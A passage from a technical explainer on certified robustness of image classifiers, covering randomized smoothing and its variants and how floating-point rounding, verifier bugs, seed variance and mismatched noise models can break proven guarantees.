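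The same reasoning applies to worst-case proofs for real images, but with more pixels, a large deviation in at least one of them is more likely. A proof at ε = 1/255 for a CIFAR-10 image applies only if none of its 3,072 values changes by more than one brightness step. To keep the chance of a larger change below one in a million, one step must be at least 6.3 standard deviations of the noise. The standard deviation can then be at most 0.16 steps, about a third of the half-step noise that such proofs failed to cover.

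## Guarantees from a classifier averaged over added noise

Running a network on noisy copies of an image shows how often random noise changes the label, but it gives no guarantee against a deliberately chosen perturbation. Randomized smoothing uses the same kind of sampling to get a worst-case guarantee for a new classifier, which adds noise to copies of each image and takes a vote among the network's labels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the largest perturbation radius within which the votes alone can guarantee that the new classifier's label stays the same. They certified labels on full-size ImageNet photographs, which at the time only smoothing could do.

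### Voting over noisy copies

The method starts from any trained network f, called the base classifier. To label an image x, the smoothed classifier g considers copies of x with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and returns the label that f gives them most often. If f gives that label with probability p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of

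R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For the two-pixel image at σ = 0.25, p is 97.7% and Φ⁻¹(p) is 2, so the radius is 0.5, which is the true distance to the label change. The formula uses only the network's labels, so it applies to any architecture, including transformers, whose attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

For a real network, nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues provide two sampling algorithms. PREDICT labels an image:

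1. Draw n noisy copies and count the labels that f gives them.
2. Take the two most frequent labels and test whether an even split between them could explain the winner's lead.
3. Return the winner if the test rules out an even split. Otherwise, abstain.

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 votes divided between two labels, the winner needs at least 67.

CERTIFY also returns a radius:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies to guess the top label.
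2. Draw 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, use it in place of p in the radius formula. Otherwise, abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because a label chosen for its high count in one batch tends to be overrepresented in that batch. On the two-pixel image, about 97,725 of 100,000 copies would get the label A, which gives a lower bound of 97.6% on A's probability and a radius of 0.493. With 1,000 copies, the radius would be about 0.43.

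Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with a ResNet-50. Their prediction algorithm, PREDICT, took 0.15 seconds to label a photograph using 100 noisy copies, but it abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

In the proof, a hypothetical opponent designs the base classifier, which must give the label A to noisy copies of x with probability p. The opponent wants the averaged classifier to return the label B at a shifted image x + δ. The regions labelled B can have a total probability of at most 1 − p under noise centred at x. Within that limit, the opponent chooses them to maximise their total probability under noise centred at x + δ.

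At a noisy image z, the ratio of value to cost is

exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²).

The ratio of the Gaussian noise density centered at x + δ to the one centered at x, both evaluated at z, depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. Among regions with a given probability under the noise around x, the one with the highest probability under the noise around x + δ is therefore everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The same reasoning underlies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart.

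For the cost to equal 1 − p, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. The shifted image is closer to it by ‖δ‖, so A keeps the probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). No other base classifier with the same p gives a lower probability, so the guarantee holds for all of them. This radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from p alone, since a classifier with the flat boundary changes its label just beyond it.

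When the boundary is curved, the certified radius can be far smaller than the distance over which the smoothed classifier keeps its label. In the earlier example, a CIFAR-10 classifier errs exactly when the noise is longer than 5.71. Smoothing it with σ = 0.1 gives a certified radius of 0.23, but the smoothed classifier keeps its label up to a distance of about 1.37, where half of the noisy copies are more than 5.71 from the original image. Smoothing also reduces the distance to the nearest label change from 5.71 to about 1.37.

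With more than two classes, a bound on the runner-up's probability can enlarge the radius. If p_A is the top label's probability and p_B the runner-up's, the radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If the top label gets 60% of the votes and no other label gets more than 10%, the radius is 0.77σ. CERTIFY assumes that all the remaining votes could go to one other label, which reduces the radius to 0.25σ.

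Later proofs reach the same result using Lipschitz constants. For any base classifier, σΦ⁻¹(p) as a function of the image has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. LipNeXt meets the same bound by using orthogonal weight matrices, which restrict what the network can compute. Smoothing does not constrain the weights, but the network has to recognise very noisy images.

### The ceiling set by sampling

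A finite number of votes can never show that p is 1. Even if all n copies get the same label, the 99.9% lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/n), which limits the radius:

| Copies, all with the same label | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

This ceiling applies even to a network that gives every image the same label, although its true radius is infinite. More sampling soon stops being worthwhile, since certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 noisy copies of the image and 5σ takes about 24 million.

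Raising σ is the practical way to certify a larger radius, but the added noise hides details needed to classify the image. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 128 brightness steps. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues labelled 67% of images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

### Denoising before classification

A network trained only on clean photographs fails under heavy noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothing such a network at σ = 0.5 gave a correct, certified label on 0.4% of ImageNet images, even at radius zero. With noise added during training, the figure was 56.5%.

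Denoised smoothing, a 2020 method, avoids retraining the classifier by placing a denoising network in front of it. The guarantee still holds because the theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier together as the base classifier. A 2022 version uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, so the denoiser doesn't need special training either.

Diffusion models learn from mixtures of an image x and standard Gaussian noise ε,

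x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where a falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step t increases. To use one in smoothing, one picks the step where √((1 − a)/a) equals σ and multiplies the noisy copy by √a. The copy then looks like a training mixture. The model estimates the noise in it as ε̂, and removing this estimate gives

x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The diffusion model removes the noise from each copy in a single run. Removing it gradually, as image generation does, would take many runs and let errors build up.

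In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) studied the error that remains after denoising, σ(ε − ε̂). On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the clean and the denoised image grew with σ. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on, a problem called covariate shift. Earlier work had trained the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead looked for noise that the denoiser handles badly, by drawing random noise and changing it in the direction that most increased the classifier's error after denoising. They then trained the classifier on the result.

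The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet at four L2 radii. The first row is from Cohen and colleagues, who tested 500 images using 100,000 noisy copies of each. The other rows are from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who tested 100 images using 10,000 noisy copies of each. Each figure is for the noise level that gave the highest certified accuracy at that radius.

| Base classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
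|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser and an ordinary classifier | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| The same, trained on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| The same, trained on the hardest denoised images | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

With 100 test images, a figure of 64% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the last two rows differ by seven images or fewer at most of the radii. The gain over the 2019 results is much larger than these differences, but it requires more computation, because every noisy copy has to pass through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and then a classifier with 87 million.

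At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images, and the best smoothed classifier certifies nearly three times as many. However, LipNeXt's certificate requires running the network only once and has no chance of sampling error.

Denoising helps less at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of images with a denoiser. SmoothAdv, which uses no denoiser and trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier, had certified 63.4%. At radius 1, the denoising method certified 46.6% and SmoothAdv 39.6%.

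### A different noise level for each image

Raising σ increases the largest radius that can be certified but lowers accuracy, and the best value varies from image to image. But the proof compares votes at two images under the same noise, so it fails if each image has its own σ. If σ jumped from 0.25 to 1 a short distance from x, we could infer nothing from the votes at x about the label beyond the jump.

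*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that σ only has to stay constant near the image. If σ is constant within a distance R_σ of the image x, and the ordinary radius for that σ is R, the label is guaranteed up to the smaller of R_σ and R. A second smoothed classifier chooses σ from the allowed noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and certifying that choice gives R_σ. The main classifier then votes on the label at the chosen level. Each certificate gets half of the permitted chance of error.

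On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies, the two stages took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. Sun and colleagues report clear gains over Multiscale, an earlier method with variable noise, but the comparison with a single noise level is less favourable. These are their ImageNet results:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
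| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

A fixed σ of 0.5 gives higher certified accuracy than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, even though the dual smoothing classifier had extra training. The fixed version's certified accuracy then falls to zero because 10,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above 3.2σ, or 1.6. Dual smoothing is therefore useful mainly for certifying some images at large radii without losing much accuracy at small ones.

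### Replacing the votes with a calculation

Estimating p from the propagated noise, as in moment propagation, would avoid most of the network runs. *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh, 2021) uses this approach during training to enlarge the certified radius of each training image. The method assumes that the values inside the network are Gaussian and that the noise has the same covariance at every position in a layer. Training ran five times as fast as with the leading sampling-based method on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times as fast on ImageNet, with a small loss in performance. An inaccurate p at this stage may make training less effective, but it does not invalidate a certificate computed afterwards from real votes.

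Lin and colleagues use a calculated p for the certificate itself. Their method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, linearises the network at the clean image to get a covariance for the logits, and adds a term for uncertainty in the last layer's weights. It converts the result to a Dirichlet distribution, draws 100,000 lists of class probabilities from it and counts how often each class has the highest probability. It then computes a Clopper–Pearson bound from the counts. Drawing the lists doesn't require running the network, so certifying an ImageNet image took 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a single-board computer, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with a small network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

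The Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. That difference can make the radius too large. For the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.7), putting the first-order flip probability of 0.012% into the radius formula gives 0.92, but the label changes at a distance of 0.7.

The ImageNet results suggest a much larger error. For networks trained without noise, Laplace-bridged smoothing gives a certified accuracy of 67.0% at radius zero and σ = 0.5, where ordinary smoothing gives 0.4%. If the networks' majority votes were really correct on two thirds of the images, ordinary smoothing's 100,000 real votes per image would have shown it. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the one it replaces when the logits vary little, but their proof does not cover the error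 from linearising the network. At σ = 0.5, the noise in a 224 × 224 image has a length of about 194, which is far too large to assume that a linear approximation is accurate. The 67.0% is therefore not comparable with the certified accuracies in the earlier tables.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, save network runs by openly weakening the guarantee. An ordinary certificate is valid for each image, apart from a small chance of a sampling error. Theirs, ProxC, is valid on average: over many images, at most 5% will have approval from the method and also a label that a perturbation has changed. It works as follows:

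1. Run ordinary smoothing certificates on a few hundred unlabelled images typical of those the system will receive.
2. Add noise to each image once and record the network's confidence.
3. Find the lowest confidence threshold that images without a certificate pass rarely enough.
4. In use, approve an image if the network's confidence on one noisy copy is above the threshold.

"Rarely enough" has to mean less than 5%, because a perturbation of length r can make approval more likely. The flat-boundary argument limits this effect and gives a target rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). At σ = 0.5, the target is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. The calibration rule always counts one extra failure as a precaution, so the lowest rate it can establish with 500 images is 1/501, or about 0.2%, and no threshold can meet the 0.08% target for r = 0.75.

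For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, these were the shares of images that each method certified, whether or not the label was correct:

| Radius | Ordinary smoothing | ProxC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | – |

ProxC needed 51 network runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label by vote, while ordinary smoothing used 2,000. When ProxC rejects an image, a system can fall back on the full certificate. At radius 0.14, this fallback raised the share of images certified to 72.4%, with an average of 829 runs per image.

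The 5% limit is on wrong approvals as a share of all images, not of approved images. If ProxC approves 56% of images, up to 9% of its approvals could be wrong, although the measured share was about 4%. Zargarbashi and colleagues also warn that the error rate can exceed 5% within a particular class, or when the images in use no longer resemble the calibration set. For example, the guarantee for a threshold set on daytime photographs does not cover photographs taken at night.

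### Leaving some noisy copies out of the vote

Some systems discard noisy copies before the vote, such as those on which the network has low confidence. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can make the usual radius wrong. If a system discards nine copies out of ten and 90% of the rest get the label A, then only 9% of all copies are both kept and labeled A, and the proof applies to that 9%, not the 90%.

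Their simplest counterexample has a single input u and σ = 1. The filter keeps a noisy copy only if it falls below −1, where the label is 0, or above 1, where the label is 1. At u = −0.1, 57.6% of the kept copies have label 0. The usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the majority label changes at u = 0, only 0.1 away.

Counting the discarded copies in the total corrects the error. Here, 18.4% of all copies survive with label 0 and 13.6% with label 1. Putting these shares into the formula for two competing labels gives a radius of exactly 0.1. The correction doesn't change the filtered classifier or require more network runs. Khilji and colleagues also examined AuditVotes, a published system with a confidence filter, and found that labels did change inside radii computed from the surviving votes alone.

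The usual radius remains valid if the set of noisy copies that the filter keeps is convex. The set of images with every pixel value between 0 and 1 is convex, so a system may discard copies outside it. But at useful noise levels, almost every copy of a large image has some value outside that range and would be discarded. Clipping the values to the range instead keeps every copy. The radius always remains valid under clipping, because a fixed operation applied to every copy is part of the base classifier.

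### What the radius covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network inside it. Suppose the two-pixel network wrongly gave the label B everywhere within 0.01 of the point (1, 0.4). At σ = 0.25, fewer than one noisy copy in 1,000 would land there, so the certified radius would only fall from 0.5 to 0.497. But the network on its own would mislabel an image 0.1 from the original. A system that relies on the certificate must therefore take the vote every time it labels an image.

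PREDICT may abstain even when a perturbation is within the certified radius. Near the edge of that radius, a perturbation can bring the top label's share of the vote down to just over one half. The smoothed classifier's label is in theory unchanged, but PREDICT will usually abstain because the sampled vote is too close to an even split.

The guarantee is also much weaker in the L∞ norm. An L2 radius of 1 on a 224 × 224 colour image allows every value to change at once by 1/388, or about two thirds of a grey level. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote shares alone certify an L2 ball and nothing beyond it, so a better conversion is impossible without more information about the network. Covering a change of eight grey levels in every value would require an L2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 copies, σ would then have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range.

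Smoothing can be compared with the deterministic verifiers on the smaller images of CIFAR-10. A change of two grey levels in every value has an L2 length of 0.43. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of images at radius 0.5, close to the 66.0% that α,β-CROWN certified directly in the L∞ norm. A change of eight grey levels has a length of 1.74. Dual smoothing certified 8.8% of images at radius 1.75, while α,β-CROWN certified 35.5% at eight grey levels. The networks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that smoothing is a poor choice when every pixel can change by several levels.

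Changing the noise distribution does not solve the problem if the noise is still independent across pixel values, with mean zero and variance σ². A base classifier could use only the average of an image's d pixel values and switch from A to B when that average rises by 10σ/√d. Averaging reduces the noise to a standard deviation of σ/√d, so by Chebyshev's inequality A gets at least 99% of the votes on the clean image. If every value rises by 20σ/√d, B gets at least 99%. A method that uses only the vote share therefore cannot certify an L∞ radius above 20σ/√d for any such noise. At σ = 0.5, this is less than seven grey levels for a 224 × 224 image. *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) is about this problem.

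These limits assume σ stays fixed as images get larger. Cohen and colleagues point out that a high-resolution image remains recognisable under stronger noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image and divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. The larger image at σ = 1 therefore contains at least as much information as the smaller one at σ = 0.25. If σ grows in proportion to √d, the L2 radius can grow with it, and the guarantee per pixel stays the same instead of shrinking.

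## Where a proven bound fails to cover the deployed system

Almost every guarantee so far describes a network that computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network rounds the result of nearly every operation, and its images vary in focus and exposure as well as in pixel noise. A correct proof may therefore not apply to the deployed network.

### Rounding and the order of addition

The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. It can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) but only every second one just above that. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 comes out as 1.

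Each unit of a network adds up many products, often thousands. The order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once, and on some systems it changes from run to run. For example, a single processor core may add from left to right, whereas a graphics processor sums several parts in parallel and then combines the results.

The differences usually affect only the last digits, but the two-pixel network can be altered so that they decide the label. Add 2²⁴ to the input of the first unit and subtract 2²⁴ from the logit of A. In real arithmetic the two constants cancel, so the image (1, 0.5) still has a margin of 1 and a certified radius of 0.5. In float32, the label depends on the order:

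- If the unit adds the two pixels first, it then computes 1.5 + 2²⁴, which rounds to 2²⁴ + 2. The logits are 2 for A and 0.5 for B, so the label is A.
- If the unit starts from 2²⁴ and adds one pixel at a time, each pixel is lost to rounding. The logit of A is 0 and the label is B.

Even with the first order, the image (0.7, 0.2) gets the label B, because 0.9 + 2²⁴ rounds to 2²⁴. That image is 0.42 from the original, well inside the certified radius.

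### Networks built to mislead verifiers

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses sums like these to build a hidden switch into a network that classifies MNIST digits with 98.11% accuracy. The switch is a unit whose output depends on the precision or order of its additions. When it is triggered, accuracy falls to 0.11%.

They tried the order-dependent switches in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor (CPU and GPU) and batches of one or ten images. They then ran eight verifiers on 100 test images. In the table, ω is the number at which adding 1 stops having an effect, which is 2²⁴ in float32 and 2⁵³ in the 64-bit format, float64:

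| Planted sum | Result from left to right | Where it was triggered | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω + 1 − ω | 0 or 1, depending on precision | At the targeted precision | All eight |
| ω in four parts, + 1, − ω in four parts, repeated 15 times | 0 | 5 of 8 environments | None |
| 2 in 512 parts, + ω − ω | 2 | 1 of 8 environments | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| 512 ones, + ω − ω | 512 | None of the 8 | All eight |

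The other four verifiers were DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. The batch size alone could trigger a switch. With PyTorch on a GPU, the network with the 15-fold sum classified digits normally in batches of ten but misclassified almost all of them when they were processed one at a time.

Many verifiers account for rounding error by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up. The resulting interval contains the exact value, but it may not contain the value a deployed network computes by adding the same numbers in a different order. For example, suppose a verifier adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω, where ω is a large number for which ω + 512 is exact in floating point but ω + 1 rounds to ω. Every step is exact, so the interval contains only 512. A deployed network that starts with ω and adds the ones one at a time still has ω after each addition, so it gets 0 when it adds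 −ω.

These attacks require control of the weights, and the hardest switch was not triggered in any tested environment. Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should catch it anyway, because listing every order a complex system might use is very hard. They recommend verifying the deployed network instead of the ideal one. In a deterministic environment, a verifier can compute its bounds with the same precision, rounding and order as the network. They do not offer a verifier that does this, and they suspect finding the worst order is NP-hard in general.

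A verifier can avoid searching for the worst order by using a looser bound. In any order, the computed sum of n numbers differs from the exact sum by at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one rounding (2⁻²⁴ in float32). For the 512 ones with ω and −ω, the exact sum is 512 and the bound allows an error of about 1,026, so the range includes 0 and the verifier would not certify the network.

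### Allowing for rounding in a Lipschitz certificate

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether Lipschitz bounds are loose enough to absorb rounding errors. Murray examined the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which does its own calculations exactly. For three ordinary float32 networks, Murray found label changes inside certified radii, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found no label changes.

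Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer, much as in the two-pixel example. Float32 numbers just above a million are multiples of 1/16, so smaller differences are lost. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at an L2 radius of 0.3. The search found label changes within that radius for 24 of them. The search also disproved 370 certificates, or 7.9%, for a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way.

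A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve this problem, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two images are. Murray's certifier instead requires

m > L·ε + E₀ + E_ε,

where E₀ limits the effect of rounding on the margin at the image itself and E_ε limits it at every image within ε. The new certifier rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. The table shows the share of test images certified on the unaltered networks:

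| Dataset | L2 radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, with float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

For the last column, the certifier also ran each network in float64 to replace some worst-case limits with measured values. CIFAR-10 lost the most because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, and its images are long vectors compared with the certified radius. A network with the same architecture trained on handwritten characters lost only 1.2 points. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. It assumes that the system rounds each operation in the standard way and does not yet cover fused operations or hardware-specific code.

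Rounding errors in the certifier can also make a certified radius too large. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found label changes inside certified radii for linear classifiers and for a neural network checked by a prominent verifier. It proposes fixing this with interval arithmetic and safe rounding. The fix accounts for rounding in the certifier's calculation, but the deployed network may still add numbers in a different order, which can change its rounding errors.

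### Rounding in a sampled certificate

The proof for randomized smoothing relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images. In floating-point arithmetic, the two images may have almost no noisy copies in common, because the last digits of a noisy pixel can retain information about the original value.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a one-pixel classifier that exploits these traces. It subtracts *a* = 210/255 from its input, adds *a* back, and returns 1 if the result exactly equals the input. At σ = 0.5, practically all of 100,000 noisy copies of the input *a* pass, which gives a certified radius of 1.26 even with the loose Hoeffding bound. But only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 pass, so the smoothed label is different at 0, a distance of only 0.82 from *a*. The same idea gave a classifier with 100% certified accuracy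 at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although each image had a label change within a distance of 1.

Their repair restricts the classifier to whole brightness steps. The algorithm calculates the Gaussian probability of each step precisely and uses random 64-bit integers to draw the noisy values, so it never adds a rounded noise value to a pixel. In the one-pixel example, the certified radius falls to 0.6, which is valid.

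The repair increased the time to certify a CIFAR-10 image from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds when one set of noise was reused for all images, and to 31.7 seconds when every image got fresh noise. It changed certified accuracy for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier by at most 0.4 percentage points.

### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming mistake, which is hard to notice when no other tool can find a label change. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore trained 26 small networks with 206 known label changes hidden in them, so any proof that one of these labels is safe must be false. The training pushed each chosen input just across the boundary and used attacked examples to make the network resist attacks elsewhere. They kept only the label changes missed by strong attacks, including one with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps.

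Three of the four verifiers tested gave false proofs. On one network with average pooling, α,β-CROWN wrongly certified all nine planted cases when it split on units and six of them when it split on inputs. NeuralSAT made the same kind of error because both tools used a library that computed bounds as if each pooling window moved by exactly its own width. When the windows overlapped or left gaps, the library gave false bounds without a warning. The library's developers used the test cases to fix the mistake.

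The 2023 version of Marabou falsely certified 19 of 20 cases on vision transformers. It had also reported every case in a vision-transformer benchmark at VNN-COMP 2023 as proven, a result later found to be unsound. Its developers suspected that the connection to an external solver was the cause, but Zhou and colleagues report no confirmed cause or fix. These errors are another reason for caution about ACT's 200 claimed proofs in 2026.

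VNN-COMP 2025 included a SoundnessBench network, and Kaulen and colleagues report that every case for it has a counterexample. The networks in the original benchmark have at most 75 inputs, so a tool that passes could still have errors that appear only with larger images or other layer types.

### What counts as a counterexample

Rounding can also make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that allowing this tolerance changes the problem and could make two contradictory answers both count as correct.

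For example, in the two-pixel image with an L∞ limit of ε = 0.49999, the smallest margin in the square is 0.00002, so the label is the same throughout the square. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, however, a tool could submit (1, −0.00001), which lies just outside the square and has the label B.

In 2026, the organisers required every counterexample to satisfy the input constraints exactly. They ran the submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running trained networks, on a CPU. If the output also violated the property exactly, the counterexample could disprove another tool's claim. If the output missed a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the counterexample went into a separate category, where it earned full points for the tool that submitted it but could not count against another tool's proof. The input (1, 0.00001), which lies inside the square and has a margin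 of 0.00002, would belong in this category.

The fixed program makes the decisions repeatable, but it also rounds numbers. The organisers acknowledge that a borderline case could still get a different decision on another system.

### New images and new training runs

Even a proof that allows for rounding covers only one image and a stated set of changes to it. If a verifier certifies 66% of 10,000 randomly chosen test images, about 66% of new images from the same source should also be certifiable, but to know which ones, the system would have to certify each image as it arrives. This is feasible with a 1-Lipschitz network but not with a verifier that needs minutes per image.

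A deployed system receives only the noisy image, so it has to centre the certificate there. If the certificate covers a norm ball and the noise is smaller than the certified radius, the clean image lies inside the ball and the network gives it the same label, though that label may be wrong.

A certificate also applies only to one set of weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST with different random seeds, stopping each when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They did the same at 84% accuracy for a task that involves detecting frost in pictures of Mars. α,β-CROWN then had five minutes to certify each of 100 test images per network. These are some of the results across the ten seeds:

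| Dataset | L∞ limit ε | Mean share certified | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.06 points for MNIST and 0.2 points for Mars frost. Le and Cao compared the variation in certified shares with the largest improvements reported by 11 papers on certified robustness. Those improvements ranged from 2 to 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

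Le and Cao's comparison is limited to networks with ordinary training, and networks trained for certification may vary less. They also chose values of ε over which the certified share falls from high to low, where small differences between networks have a large effect on that share.

Choosing the best seed does not reliably help. Le and Cao split the test images into two halves and compared the networks' scores on each. The correlation between halves was always at least 0.97 for MNIST, but fell as low as 0.31 for Mars frost. With only 50 images in each half, chance may explain much of the weaker correlation. A module retrained with a new seed also needs new certificates.

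### Noise that does not match the certified set

A worst-case certificate covers any noise that stays inside its set, including correlated noise, but correlation affects how often noise leaves the set. In a 224 × 224 colour image, independent noise with a standard deviation of half a brightness step almost never leaves an L2 ball of radius 1. If all values instead share one random offset with the same standard deviation, the noise leaves the ball in 19% of draws.

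The effect reverses for an L∞ limit of one brightness step. The shared offset exceeds the limit in 4.6% of draws, while independent noise exceeds it at some pixel in almost every draw. So an engineer needs to know the noise's correlations as well as its strength to say how often a certificate applies.

Boxes can also allow for noise that depends on brightness, since interval propagation and linear relaxation accept a different range for each pixel. In the two-pixel example, an exact verifier can certify ranges of almost two standard deviations when both pixels have noise of 0.25, and almost 2.5 when they have the shot-and-read values of 0.25 and 0.20. In use, the clean brightness that sets the noise level is unknown, so the ranges must allow for that uncertainty.

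Bounds on the flip probability depend on the noise model, so a bound computed for independent Gaussian noise does not apply to banding or shot noise, even if the average variance is the same. In randomized smoothing, the camera's noise counts as a perturbation, so it must fall within the certified radius.

Changes in exposure and focus usually exceed any radius that these methods can certify. Brightening a 224 × 224 colour image by 1% changes it by an L2 distance of 1.9 if its root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, which is nearly twice the larger radius tested for LipNeXt. Averaging each pixel with its left and right neighbours changes the values beside a sharp black-and-white edge by a third of the full range, or 85 brightness steps.

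Enlarging the ball does not solve the problem. With pixel values from 0 to 1, every image's L∞ ball of radius 0.5 contains the same uniform grey image, so no network can certify different labels for two images at that radius.

### Describing the changes in physical terms

A perturbation set fits the deployed system better when it contains the changes the camera can produce. For exposure, one can multiply the image x by a brightness factor t and add this multiplication to the front of the network. The verifier then has one input, t, instead of thousands of independent pixels. ReLUs can represent clipping at white, so that can be added too. A mixture of the sharp image and a fixed blurred copy can be added in the same way because it is linear in its mixing factor.

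For the two-pixel image, the exposure model gives t·(1, 0.5). Both units stay active for every positive t and the margin is t, so the label never changes. At a quarter of the original exposure, the image is (0.25, 0.125), a distance of 0.84 from the original. No ball around the original image could certify the label of this dimmer image, because the nearest label change is 0.5 away.

The proof now depends on the exposure model being accurate. Real photographs contain noise and processing effects that the model omits, so the set should also include images within some remaining error of each modelled image. At a quarter of the exposure, this error must be smaller than 0.125, the distance to the nearest label change. A model that starts from raw sensor data must also include demosaicking, denoising and compression, some of which are hard to bound.

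Camera movement is harder to describe with a formula, and separate ranges for each pixel, as in MetaRoom, allow images that no camera could produce. A generative model can keep the pixels consistent with one another. This second network turns a few numbers, such as camera position and lighting, into an image. Joining it to the perception module lets a verifier bound the label over a range of positions and lighting, although the combined network is larger and harder to bound.

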